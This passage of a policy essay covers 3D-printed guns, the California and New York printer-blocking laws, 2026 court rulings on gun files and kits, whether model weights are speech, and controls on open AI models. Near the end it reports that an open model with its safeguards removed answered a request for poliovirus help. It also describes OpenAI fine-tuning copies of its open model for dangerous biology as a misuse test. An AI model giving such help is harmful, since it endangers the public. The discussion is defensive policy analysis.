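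Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's new printer law, put the increase at 1,000% in a statement reproduced in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026). That is a fair rounding of the exact figure, 916%, but the percentage is so large mainly because the starting number was small. In 2024 police found about 16 printed guns per city. By comparison, Los Angeles police alone recovered 1,921 ghost guns of all kinds in 2021.

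These numbers are consistent with some switching from kits to printing, but not a lot. California's ghost gun recoveries, which include printed guns, fell by 2,624 between 2021 and 2024. If all 293 of the additional printed guns had been recovered in California, recoveries of other ghost guns would have fallen by 2,917, and printed guns would have replaced about a tenth of those. This comparison is crude because the years don't quite match and police outside those 20 cities also find printed guns.

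The true number of printed guns is probably higher than the count. For the most common American type, the maker prints only the frame or receiver and buys the barrel, slide and other parts, so an officer could easily mistake the gun for one built from a kit. But police had probably become better at spotting printed guns by 2024, which would exaggerate the growth.

It is also unclear how much of the growth the kit rules caused. The surge in new gun files came in 2021 and 2022, and much of it came before the federal rule. Printers were also spreading for reasons unrelated to guns. The head of the Association of 3D Printing, a trade group, told the Associated Press that the world had about 30,000 3D printers in 2012 and has more than 3 million now.

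Supporters of the California law cite seizures that included more than printed guns. In February 2026 police in Santa Rosa took 167 guns and three printers from a man they suspected of making ghost guns. According to Bauer-Kahan, 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers. A printed gun normally has no serial number to obliterate, so most of these guns probably came from factories. That month, officers in Lucerne Valley found a printed assault rifle and more than 130 Polymer80 jigs, a year and a half after that company closed.

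Other cases fit Everytown's account better. Investigators in Santa Clara County searched the apartment of a man on probation for domestic violence and found a printer still running in a closet. Everytown's *Crime Watch* describes an 18-year-old in San Jose who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in his bedroom. One person with a printer can evidently arm quite a few others, so the number of makers may matter less than how many guns each one makes.

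The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, dismisses gun printing as "rare, impractical, and already outlawed" in *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026). "Rare" is fair if the comparison is with ghost guns as a whole. "Impractical" fits a gun made almost entirely of plastic, like the Liberator, but it doesn't fit a printed frame with a factory-made barrel and slide nearly as well. The scarcity of fully printed guns is not very reassuring, because most people who print guns have little reason to make a fully printed one. "Already outlawed" is true in California, where only a licensed manufacturer may print a gun, but by one count only 17 states ban or regulate printed guns at all.

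### The gun in the UnitedHealthcare case

On December 4, 2024, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, on a street in Manhattan. Police said the weapon was probably a printed gun. Everytown describes it as a homemade gun with a printed frame and a printed silencer.

A frame and a silencer each count as a firearm, so someone with a printer could make the two parts whose purchase gun law would normally regulate. The kit companies had used the same gap with unfinished frames, which a digital file now replaced.

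The killing showed that a gun with a printed frame could be used in a planned murder at close range. One case can't show how often criminals use such guns, or whether this killer would have found another weapon without a printed one. Its influence on politics is clearer. Everytown says many Americans first heard of printed guns through the killing. The following month, a federal task force sent President Biden a report on printed guns and conversion devices, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Takes Action to Combat Emerging Firearm Threats* (2025).

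### Printed conversion devices

Police have also found more of the conversion devices that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. They reported 5,816 to ATF in 2023 alone, while the gun-review site Pew Pew Tactical cites an ATF figure of more than 5,400 for 2017 to 2021.

Nobody has published a national count of how many of these devices were printed. People also make them from metal, and ATF's totals combine the two. One website claims more than 11,000 downloads for a single design, which is some indirect evidence of demand for the files. California police have also found printed devices, in one case while investigating a 16-year-old San Diego student whom they suspected of supplying guns.

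Printing may matter more for conversion devices than for guns. Someone who prints a frame still has to find a barrel and a slide, but someone who prints a conversion device needs only an ordinary pistol to put it in. The 2022 rule on kits could do little about this because Congress had banned the devices long before, so there was no legal trade for ATF to close, and the pistol usually comes from a factory and has a serial number.

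### Europe, where barrels are controlled too

American printed guns depend on a legal market in barrels and slides. The European Union's firearms directive treats barrels, slides and bolts as essential components and regulates them much like complete guns. In most of Europe, therefore, someone who prints a frame still has to obtain several other controlled parts.

Designers have responded with what Everytown calls hybrid guns. Most of the parts are printed, and the rest are ordinary hardware that no country regulates as gun parts. Everytown warns that these designs could undermine the gun laws that have protected Europe from American levels of violence. It does not support this forecast with a count of hybrid guns recovered by European police.

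In an earlier European attack, in October 2019, a man who had failed to break into a synagogue in Halle, Germany, killed two people nearby with homemade guns, some of which had printed parts. The guns jammed repeatedly, but designs have improved since then, so the attack is weak evidence about the reliability of the hybrids available now.

When new designs for printable guns surged in 2021 and 2022, the biggest increase was in designs that need commercial gun parts. Where people can buy factory-made parts, designers evidently prefer them or expect their users to. European controls on gun parts seem to push makers toward a harder, less dependable method without stopping them. The United States could try the same approach by regulating barrels, and California has taken a small step in that direction. According to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047* (2026), companies that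 sell a barrel on its own there must now give buyers certain notices and check their age.

### Regulating the machine

New York and California have mostly targeted printers instead. Once the files are public and the plastic is an ordinary product, the printer is the only specialized thing someone still needs to print a gun. California had already banned sales of printers and mills whose main purpose is making guns. The new laws cover general-purpose printers, which people use for toys, prosthetic limbs and aircraft parts.

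This makes the printer a much broader target for regulation than the kit. Few manufacturers made kits, and the kits had essentially one use. A printer law affects everyone who buys a consumer machine, to stop the very few who want to make a gun.

New York's governor signed the first of the two laws on May 27, 2026, as part of the state budget, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the second, AB 2047, on September 26. The laws share a central idea but differ in important details.

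| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled mills | 3D printers |
| What they must refuse to make | Guns, unfinished frames and receivers, other major gun components, conversion devices | Guns, finished or unfinished frames and receivers, conversion devices |
| Who sets the standard | State officials, after advice from an expert group | The state justice department, after ASTM International publishes a standard |
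| What could stop the mandate | The expert group finds it technically infeasible | ASTM publishes nothing by July 1, 2029, or its standard does not show that blocking is feasible |
| Likely start of the sales ban | About mid-2029 | About mid-2031 |
| Exemptions | Buyers with both a state gunsmith license and a federal firearms license | Printers used only to make entertainment props, and any exceptions the department adds |

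Neither list mentions silencers, although the weapon in the UnitedHealthcare case included a printed one. California's law also doesn't cover mills. Someone there who is blocked from printing gun parts could use a mill instead, though a desktop mill marketed for gun making costs $3,250, more than ten times the price of a basic printer.

### New York's timetable

The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) gives state officials 90 days to convene a working group that includes experts in printing, artificial intelligence, digital security and gun regulation. The group then has up to a year to recommend how well the blocking technology must perform and how to make it hard to get around. The state has nine months after that to write rules, and the sales ban begins a year later. If the 90 days began when the governor signed the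 law and each step takes the full time allowed, the ban will begin in about May 2029.

The group can also report that the requirement is not technically feasible. The state then doesn't have to issue rules until the group changes its mind, and the sales ban can't start without those rules.

The law also lets the state build a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer companies and software developers. Officials must prevent leaks and misuse. Oddly, a state trying to keep these files from spreading may end up maintaining a large, up-to-date collection of them, but detection software would be hard to test without one.

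The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), which contains the sales ban, lets the attorney general go to court to stop illegal sales and sets a civil penalty of $5,000 per product for firms that count as part of the gun industry. Even someone who holds both gun licenses must get the attorney general's written permission before buying a printer without the blocking technology.

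### California's wait for ASTM

AB 2047 began as a much stricter bill. The June 2026 version would have banned sales of printers that lack blocking technology from December 2029, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It would also have made disabling the technology in order to make guns a crime. Lawmakers dropped the new crime in early July, and in mid-August they replaced the fixed date and the penalties with a plan that waits for an outside standard. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) includes the bill's text and legislative history.

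The remaining provisions depend on ASTM International, a private organization that publishes technical standards for materials and products. Starting no later than July 2027, the state justice department must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is technically feasible, the department has two years to write its own rules. The sales ban begins one year after that. If ASTM has published no such standard by July 1, 2029, the department can stop checking.

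Staff of the Public Safety Committee had heard that ASTM would publish a few months before September 2028. On that schedule, the department's rules would be due around mid-2030 and the ban would begin around mid-2031. Much press coverage gave a date of 2029, from earlier versions of the bill.

The department can go beyond ASTM's standard, depart from it, or borrow from another state's rules, but it can't start without ASTM. ASTM is a private body that works by consensus, and its members may include companies that dislike the mandate, so it can prevent the California ban by not agreeing on a standard in time. Legislators had a practical reason to accept that risk, since committee staff doubted that the justice department had the expertise to write such a standard alone.

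People who already own a printer can keep and use it under either law. But once California's ban begins, an owner who sells an old printer without blocking technology will break the law unless the department has made an exception. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, is only partly right that existing machines will be exempt. The June bill specifically allowed people to resell printers they had bought earlier, but the final text does not. New York's ban has no exception for used machines either.

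### How a printer would recognize a gun part

A print job begins as a digital model of an object. A program called a slicer divides the model into thin layers and converts them into instructions, which the printer's built-in software follows. Screening could take place in the slicer, in the printer or on a remote server.

The basic method is to compare each new design with a library of known gun parts and reject anything too similar. The software has to compare shapes, dimensions and other structural features, because a trivial change to a file would defeat a simple search for exact copies. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth, likened the software to a phone app that identifies a tree or flower from a picture. Physna sells this kind of technology and says it is mature and ready for the job.

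It is hard to decide how similar is too similar, because many gun parts look like ordinary objects. Barros Farrar gives pipes and hooks as examples in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. A strict setting will block some harmless brackets and tubes, while a loose one will let altered gun parts through.

Because almost all printing is harmless, even accurate software would produce mostly false alarms. If one print job in 100,000 were a gun part, and the software caught every gun part but wrongly blocked one harmless job in 1,000, it would block about 100 harmless jobs for each gun part. These numbers are invented, and the real ones might be better or worse, but they show why the accuracy required by the eventual standard matters so much. California's June bill would have required the justice department to set acceptable error rates, but the final law leaves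 those rates undecided.

### Whether it can work

Everytown told legislators that "the technology already exists", which is true in a limited sense, since companies already sell software that compares shapes. However, committee staff could not find any performance standard for detecting gun files, and identifying a known part is easier than identifying one that somebody has deliberately disguised. Both legislatures seem to have had doubts, because both made the mandate depend on a later finding that it is feasible.

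A coalition of technology and civil rights groups that opposed AB 2047 argued that people need very little skill to alter a design so that the software doesn't detect it, and that they can also modify a printer or build one from common components. The Association of 3D Printing supports both states' laws, but its chairman, Bill Decker, says the idea is "not going to work" and calls it mostly a political statement.

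Barros Farrar describes supporters as betting on friction. They hope most would-be makers will give up when the printer blocks a print, so the software doesn't have to stop everyone. The history of kits partly supports this, because their main appeal was convenience. But the online community that designs printed guns already tests and updates its files together. If one skilled designer finds a way past the software, beginners can download the result. The friction would then last only until the shared files were updated, and the standard would have to require frequent software updates.

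Millions of printers without the software are already in use, and people can buy more until the bans begin. The California Rifle and Pistol Association, a gun-rights group, says criminals could also buy a printer in another state. But manufacturers may prefer to sell one version with the software nationwide rather than make special models for two of the largest state markets, which could make out-of-state purchases less of a problem.

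### Privacy and speech

A printer that blocks gun parts has to check every print job. The coalition argued that printers lack the computing power to do this themselves, so companies would have to send print jobs to their own servers, where they could see whether a customer was making a medical device or equipment for a protest. The laws neither require nor forbid companies to collect the files. A slicer usually runs on an ordinary computer, which could perhaps do the comparison locally, but a company might well find it easier to run one central library than to update millions of customers' computers. A privacy rule in the eventual standards would answer much of this objection.

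EFF complained that New York's proposal had no safeguards for privacy or creative expression, and that a companion measure could expose researchers and journalists to felony charges for sharing files. EFF and other critics also fear that governments or companies will find new uses for the screening system once it exists. Barros Farrar mentions protest symbols, spare parts and fan art of copyrighted characters as possible targets. The worry is reasonable, although there are no current plans to extend the system beyond guns, because adding an item to a library of forbidden shapes would be much easier than building the library.

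Whether the law is constitutional is unsettled. The Judiciary Committee's staff thought that forcing companies to install software might count as compelled speech, but that software that blocks certain prints is arguably functional rather than expressive. They saw less risk under the Second Amendment because the law regulates commercial sales of a machine, not guns. Newsom signed AB 2047 on the same day as several other gun measures, and Zinshteyn (2026), in *Newsom signs new gun control laws*, expects court challenges to some of them.

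Bauer-Kahan presents the law as consumer protection that has to keep up with technology. Everytown says California's earlier laws punished people after they had made guns, whereas blocking would prevent the guns from being made. After the August amendments, *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), from Everytown's affiliate Moms Demand Action, emphasized that the requirement applied to consumer printers. The California Police Chiefs Association similarly said that the June bill left people free to own printers and use them lawfully.

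Critics would rather punish misuse than restrict tools. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* quotes one who says, "We don’t require lathes to phone home before turning metal." The worry about printers is that, unlike lathes, they don't require a skilled operator. *Lawmakers vs Logic*, in the trade publication All3DP, argues that serial numbers, background checks and rules on unfinished receivers do more good than blocking software, because they make parts harder to get and finished guns harder to sell. California's falling ghost gun counts are consistent with that view, but those measures do little about frames printed at home.

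If blocking works, it will probably work best on people like the teenagers in Everytown's examples, who might buy a new printer, download a popular file and give up when the file won't print. Someone who makes guns to sell has more reason to look for an altered file, and could keep using an old printer.

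## 2026: court rulings on gun files and on the parts rule

Defense Distributed was a plaintiff in two constitutional cases that federal judges decided in 2026. In February it lost its challenge to a New Jersey law against sharing gun files. In August it won a challenge to the 2022 rule on gun parts, which the Supreme Court had upheld on other grounds the year before. Past experience would have suggested the opposite results, because governments had failed for years to keep gun files offline and had had more success regulating gun parts.

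### New Jersey's law on sharing gun files

In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to print a gun or gun part without a manufacturer's license, or to distribute a gun file to anyone in the state who lacks that license. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its request for Supreme Court review, quotes the law's definition of "distribute", which includes publishing, displaying, sharing and advertising, whether or not anyone pays. Both offenses are second-degree crimes, which in New Jersey usually carry five to ten years in prison.

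New Jersey's law goes further than the Commerce Department's rule, which applies to posting files for complete guns, frames and receivers online. The state law also covers magazines and other components, and emailing a file privately can violate it. It defines a printer as a computer-driven machine that can make an object from a digital model, which appears to include mills. But the law restricts only what people in New Jersey receive, so a publisher elsewhere can comply by screening them out, as Defense Distributed does.

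### When code counts as speech

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation argued that the law restricts speech because all computer code is speech. On February 12, 2026, a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected that argument. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote the opinion, which the plaintiffs attached to Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time to File a Petition* (2026).

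Krause first considered whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code. If it does, a court must then ask whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict the code, and may still uphold the restriction.

The idea that code is speech comes mostly from lawsuits around 2000 over encryption and DVD-copying software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption programs online to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, compared source code, the human-readable text of a program, to a musical score. Most people can't read either one, but specialists use them to communicate. Krause thought the comparison failed because code, unlike a score, can make a machine act without conveying an idea to anyone. Krause also borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank is a very good way to teach someone how to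 rob a bank, though nobody thinks that makes the robbery speech.

The court held that people who want First Amendment coverage must show that the restricted use of their code communicates ideas. Krause listed what judges should consider:

- the technical nature of the code, including whether people or only machines can read it
- how people use it in practice
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
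- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what, if anything, it communicates

Krause found a closer comparison in cases about navigational charts. Courts have treated a chart that pilots rely on as more like a compass than a book, even though it is full of information. A gun file might be similar, since many people who download one presumably want to print the gun, not study the file. But Krause did not draw that conclusion, and the court did not decide whether gun files are speech.

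### What the complaint left out

The plaintiffs lost because their complaint alleged too few facts. At this early stage, a court accepts a plaintiff's factual allegations as true but not bare conclusions, and Krause found facts missing on two points.

The complaint did not make clear which files New Jersey's law restricted. It grouped everything the company publishes as "digital firearms information", including designs and plain text about federal gun laws. The New Jersey law does not restrict writing about gun laws. Krause could not tell whether the files "concerning" the Liberator contained a design for the pistol or an account of its history.

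The plaintiffs also failed to explain in their complaint how people used the files or what ideas the files conveyed. They said that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". The trial judge had offered them a chance to add details, but they had declined, probably because they wanted a ruling that all code is speech. A more detailed complaint might have won coverage for some files, but it would have invited the court to consider them one at a time.

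Two other claims failed. The Second Amendment claim failed because the plaintiffs did not allege that the law had stopped any of them from printing a gun. They also called the law vague because it covers files that "may be used" to program a printer, and a file that is useless to one programmer may be useful to another. Krause answered that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun part is a question of fact, which juries routinely decide even when the answer is hard to find.

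The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* overstates the result, because the court found only that these plaintiffs had not shown a barrier. They cannot refile the same claims, but another publisher could bring a better complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) saw some good news for technology companies, because the court confirmed that the First Amendment can cover code. As von Sohsten noted in April, no federal court had finally decided whether the First Amendment protects distributing gun files.

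### The petition to the Supreme Court

On April 10, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, and on August 10 the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take it (No. 26-184). Their petition raises two questions. The first is where the case should be heard. A Texas judge transferred it to New Jersey in 2021, the Fifth Circuit held the transfer unlawful a year later, and the New Jersey court refused to send it back. The second is whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or covers it only after its publisher shows that it is expressive.

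The plaintiffs say the Third Circuit considered the code's function at the wrong stage. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment covers code that communicates, and a court considers what the code does when deciding how far the government may regulate that code. Under Krause's approach, a court can decline to apply the First Amendment at all because of what the code does. A publisher may therefore have to explain its files in technical detail before the government has to justify the law.

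Krause rejected *Junger*'s reasoning by name, but the two courts may disagree less than the plaintiffs suggest. *Junger* was about source code that a professor wrote for teaching, and Krause noted that gun designs may not fit neatly into the categories courts use for software. The plaintiffs also rely on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld the ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program did. New Jersey could win on the same ground even if the Supreme Court ruled that gun files are speech.

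New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition. The U.S. Supreme Court's online record of the case, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that the Court asked for a response on September 24 and that the state filed its opposition on November 25. As of December 2, the record listed no decision on whether the Court would hear the case. The request for a response suggests that at least one justice wanted a closer look, but the Court turns down most petitions.

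### California's suit and the Florida case

California also sued distributors of gun files in February 2026. The same month, a group of distributors sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, in federal court in Orlando, Florida. CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the Florida case as a civil-rights action.

In 2020 the Fifth Circuit held that Defense Distributed could sue New Jersey's attorney general in Texas because he had directed his enforcement efforts at a Texas company. Officials who pursue publishers in other states may therefore have to defend themselves in courts there.

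The Florida judge ruled on February 27, 15 days after Krause. According to Defense Distributed's petition, the judge called the Third Circuit's approach "persuasive" and refused the distributors temporary protection because they had also supplied too few facts. The petition cites this as evidence that the new test is spreading. This evidence is early because it comes from one trial judge's ruling on a request for temporary protection, and the distributors have since amended their complaint.

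### Why a Texas judge struck down the parts rule

On August 17, 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Blanche*, Judge Reed O'Connor in Fort Worth held that the 2022 rule's provisions on parts kits and unfinished frames and receivers violate the Second and Fifth Amendments. O'Connor had struck down the whole rule in 2023. Both sides agreed that the Supreme Court had left the constitutional questions open.

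The Second Amendment ruling applies the Supreme Court's 2022 test, which requires the government to show that a restriction on conduct the Amendment covers fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns. Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional* quotes O'Connor as writing that the parties "do not appear to dispute" that the Amendment covers making and repairing guns. The government therefore had to find historical rules similar to its own.

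It cited colonial requirements to test gun barrels and old laws on storing gunpowder. O'Connor thought those laws were mainly meant to prevent accidents, whereas the 2022 rule is meant to make homemade guns traceable. He also wrote that making one's own guns was "common and indeed foundational to establishing our Nation". NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, notes that the opinion cites NRA-ILA's litigation director on private gunmaking.

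Even if that history is right, it doesn't settle the case. The rule mostly regulates businesses that sell parts, not people who make guns at home, so how early governments treated gun sellers may be more relevant. The Supreme Court also said in 2024 that a modern gun law does not need a "historical twin". On appeal, the government might do better to argue that a right to make a gun does not include a right to buy a nearly finished one without a background check.

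O'Connor's other reason was vagueness. The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what it prohibits. ATF's test of whether a buyer could "readily" finish a part listed eight factors and left room for others. O'Connor thought the test amounted to "guesswork and intuition". The exemption for raw material had a similar problem. It ends when an object becomes "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished gun part, which O'Connor said happens "at some unknown point" between a block of metal and a finished gun.

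This objection is stronger for a roughly shaped piece of metal than for a complete pistol kit. Courts are usually reluctant to let people argue that a law is unclear for others when it clearly covers their own conduct. Being able to ask ATF for a ruling does not answer O'Connor's complaint that the rule left the decision to ATF's "subjective determination".

### What the injunction covers

The plaintiffs lost three other claims, all under the Administrative Procedure Act, according to Cat Outdoors' *The Ghost Gun Rule Survived the Supreme Court* (2026), an article on a gun-enthusiast site. Those losses probably narrowed the ruling, because that law allows a judge to set a rule aside for everyone, as O'Connor had done in 2023. This time he issued a permanent injunction that protects only Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation, and the foundation's current and future members.

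The injunction also covers only four of Defense Distributed's product lines: its M1911 80% frames, G80 build kit, unfinished receiver and grip module. ATF can still enforce the rule against every other company. The order does not protect a foundation member who deals in another company's kits.

Commentators emphasized the words "future members", since anyone can join the foundation. The protection for Defense Distributed probably matters more, because the rule mainly binds sellers. On its face, the injunction stops ATF from using the rule to require serial numbers or background checks when the company sells those products. State laws still apply, so the effect should be greatest in states without a ghost gun law.

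An appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit, which ruled against ATF on the same provisions in 2023. Eric Tirschwell of Everytown Law called O'Connor's decision "egregiously wrong" and said the Justice Department should appeal. Gun Owners of America urged the department not to. The department had defended the rule in O'Connor's court but did not immediately comment on the ruling.

ATF could also change the rule itself, but it has not publicly committed to doing so. In its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated on May 7, 2026, the agency said it was still reviewing its "more technically challenging" rules and would propose changes on frames and receivers only if the review showed they were necessary. The public could then comment on the proposal. ATF had already proposed to repeal other gun rules that courts had struck down or blocked, and O'Connor's ruling gives it a similar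 reason to narrow this one.

### Files and parts compared

The 2026 rulings suggest that the law allows governments to restrict more information than they can control in practice. The Liberator's history alone could give the impression that governments can regulate only objects.

New Jersey's law survived a vagueness challenge and the federal rule on parts did not, partly because a gun file is easier to define than an unfinished part. Someone can test whether a file will program a printer to make a gun part, but a piece of metal can be at any stage between a raw block and a finished receiver. Any rule that regulates an unfinished object by how easily a buyer could complete it will have some version of this problem. A legislature could reduce the problem by setting a fixed threshold, but ATF's earlier experience shows that companies would then design products to fall just short of it.

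Krause's test for speech can be criticized on similar grounds, because it also lists several considerations without weighting them. Judges have more reason to accept unweighted considerations in a test they apply themselves than in a rule that can make someone a criminal. But a publisher in New Jersey still cannot know in advance which files the First Amendment covers.

The Constitution can protect objects too, and the Second Amendment covers guns. The Third Circuit did not decide whether there is a right to print a gun, because no plaintiff had alleged that the law stopped them from doing so. In Texas, the plaintiffs included a company that makes the parts ATF wanted to regulate, so O'Connor could address the Second Amendment question.

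The two decisions are not equally firm. Krause ruled on a complaint with too few facts, while O'Connor decided the constitutional claims themselves, but only for a few parties and products. Higher courts could change both results. Even if New Jersey keeps its law, it will have trouble enforcing it against anonymous people who share files from abroad.

### Are model weights speech?

If a government tried to stop a developer from publishing model weights, the developer could make much the same argument as Defense Distributed. But none of the court cases described here involved weights, so whether the First Amendment protects them is unsettled.

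In 2024, while NTIA was preparing its report on open models, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and other signatories warned the agency that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment and hinder "scientific dialogue". They relied on the cases that had treated source code as speech.

Rozenshtein (2024), a law professor, replied in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that those cases don't apply. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read. Weights are billions of numbers, and even an expert cannot understand them without running the model or analyzing it with a computer. In this respect they resemble object code, the version of a program meant for machines. Rozenshtein generally supports open models and was arguing only about what the Constitution requires.

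Krause's considerations, which came two years later, mostly support this view, but each also leaves a developer something to argue.

| Consideration | Reasons to treat weights as functional | Reasons to treat weights as speech |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Nobody can read the numbers directly | Researchers can analyze them with software |
| Use | Many people download weights to run a model | Some download them to study how it works |
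| Who communicates with whom | The developer supplies instructions to a user's computer | Scientists share weights so that others can check their results |
| Purpose | The weights make a computer produce outputs | Publication may also be part of a scientific exchange |
| Message | The numbers state no idea by themselves | Publishing them can be a protest against regulation |

A company that releases weights mainly as a product would probably have a weak claim, but a university team that publishes them with a paper so that others can test its findings would have a better one. Rozenshtein answered the argument that weights are scientific data by saying that people mainly use them to run models. But Krause's test allows for code with more than one purpose. In an earlier encryption case, the Ninth Circuit gave weight to evidence that cryptographers used source code in peer review. An AI researcher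 could offer similar evidence about weights, the kind of detail the gun-file plaintiffs left out.

Other lawyers would protect much more. Blackman (2020), who represents Defense Distributed, argues in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* that the First Amendment protects data in general, and calls gun files expressive "in every sense". That argument would seem to cover model weights as well. In their petition to the Supreme Court, the company's lawyers add that judges should not deny a new medium protection because it is unfamiliar, and note that the Court has protected films and video games. One difference is that people watch films and play games, but hardly anyone looks at the weights themselves.

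Rozenshtein accepts that the video game example also supports the rights of users. A government could not ban the sale of a game just because its object code is not speech, since the ban would stop people from playing it. Limits on weights might similarly violate the rights of people who want to use a model. Rozenshtein thinks this would rarely matter because most people use models through a company's service. That argument is less convincing for people who need to keep their data private or modify the model, which a company's service may not allow.

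The government's motive could matter even if model weights are not speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a state law that kept pharmacies from selling data about doctors' prescriptions to certain buyers. As Krause reads the case, the Court assumed that the data was a mere commodity but struck down the law because it discriminated by viewpoint. A government that blocked only the models whose political answers it disliked could lose in court for the same reason.

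Even if a court treated weights as speech, the government could still defend a restriction. Rozenshtein discusses a developer who publishes weights as a protest, and thinks the government would win if it had an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricted no more speech than necessary. Under that standard, a limit on models that tests have shown can help someone make a dangerous virus would be easier to defend than a limit on every model above a certain size.

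## 2023 to 2026: physical controls against misuse of open AI models

A ban on publishing model weights can hold back only models that are still private, whatever courts decide about weights and free speech. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI asked for a report on open models. NTIA delivered it in July 2024 and recommended that the government improve its ability to monitor open models but not yet restrict their publication.

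The agency's test of marginal risk made that outcome likely, because it counted a danger only if it exceeded the risks from closed models, from older technology and from existing open models. NTIA found such risks "difficult to assess based on current evidence". Some companies treated the lack of evidence as an argument for openness. GitHub, which hosts software projects, told the agency that the evidence did not justify restrictions, and the data company Databricks wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level". In effect, anyone who wanted a restriction had to prove the danger first. That requirement was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now, because models have become much more capable.

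### Holding models back or defending elsewhere

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the argument continued without a settled federal policy. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) proposed using a risk assessment to decide how openly a developer may release each model. Developers would publish some models fully, share others under restrictions and withhold the rest. They object that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another releases a comparable one after minimal testing. But their proposal has the same problem, since it works only if every capable developer takes part.

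The EU has moved a little in this direction. Its voluntary code of practice of July 2025 advises developers to adopt core safety measures before releasing any general-purpose model, open or closed. For open models, it emphasizes work before release because they are so difficult to monitor afterwards.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, goes further and argues for banning open-weight models that fail a government safety review. The Trump administration now runs a voluntary review of advanced models, but it apparently leaves out open-weight ones, and MacCarthy wants them included. The usual objection is that people abroad will download a banned model anyway. MacCarthy answers that users would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, the main library of open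 models, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that US law can reach all of these companies.

That is true of most users but not all. GitHub similarly told NTIA that files posted online are obscure by default and become widely available only when platforms spread them. A ban would therefore keep a dangerous model away from ordinary businesses and casual users, but it would do much less to stop someone who already has a copy, or who gets one through BitTorrent and runs it at home. MacCarthy accepts that foreign data centers and customers are a real gap, and hopes that China will cooperate in closing it.

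Other proposals leave the models alone and try to control the physical materials a person would need to cause harm with a model's help. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a notice from a think tank that helped organize the letter, adds that Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of American DNA companies signed too. AI companies have an obvious reason to prefer a rule that applies to another industry. The DNA companies' support is harder to dismiss because they would have to do the screening.

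### What models add to biological misuse

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology comes from a randomized trial by the research group Active Site. Staff of Sentinel Bio, which co-funded the trial, summarize the results in IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Active Site recruited 153 novices for eight weeks of laboratory work and gave a random subset access to mid-2025 language models. The models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus from scratch, but the people who had them did better than the control group on 16 of 17 individual tasks.

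The essay does not give the size of those differences, so some may have been small. Its writers bet that this will be the last such trial to find no overall effect. They work on DNA security and have an interest in the threat being taken seriously, but the bet is reasonable. A novice who improves at nearly every step may still fail at the whole project because of one hard step, and that can change quickly as models improve.

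The trial did not separate open models from closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If that still held, open models would match the best closed models of mid-2025 sometime between late 2025 and spring 2027. The trial's result is therefore a rough guide to what open models can do for a novice now, but it is of little use for predicting what next year's models will do.

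OpenAI ran a more direct test before it released two open-weight models in August 2025. Its researchers trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as a determined misuser might. The copies still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already sold, and in biology they were at most slightly ahead of other open models. The marginal risk was small by NTIA's test, but OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result applies only to that release.

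The difference in supervision between open and closed models may matter more than the difference in knowledge. MacCarthy reports that a Chinese open model, with its safeguards removed, answered when Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked for help making poliovirus to start a pandemic. The answer may not have been correct or usable, and people can sometimes get around the safeguards of closed models too. But only the owner of a closed model can notice such a request and close the account.

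### How DNA companies screen an order

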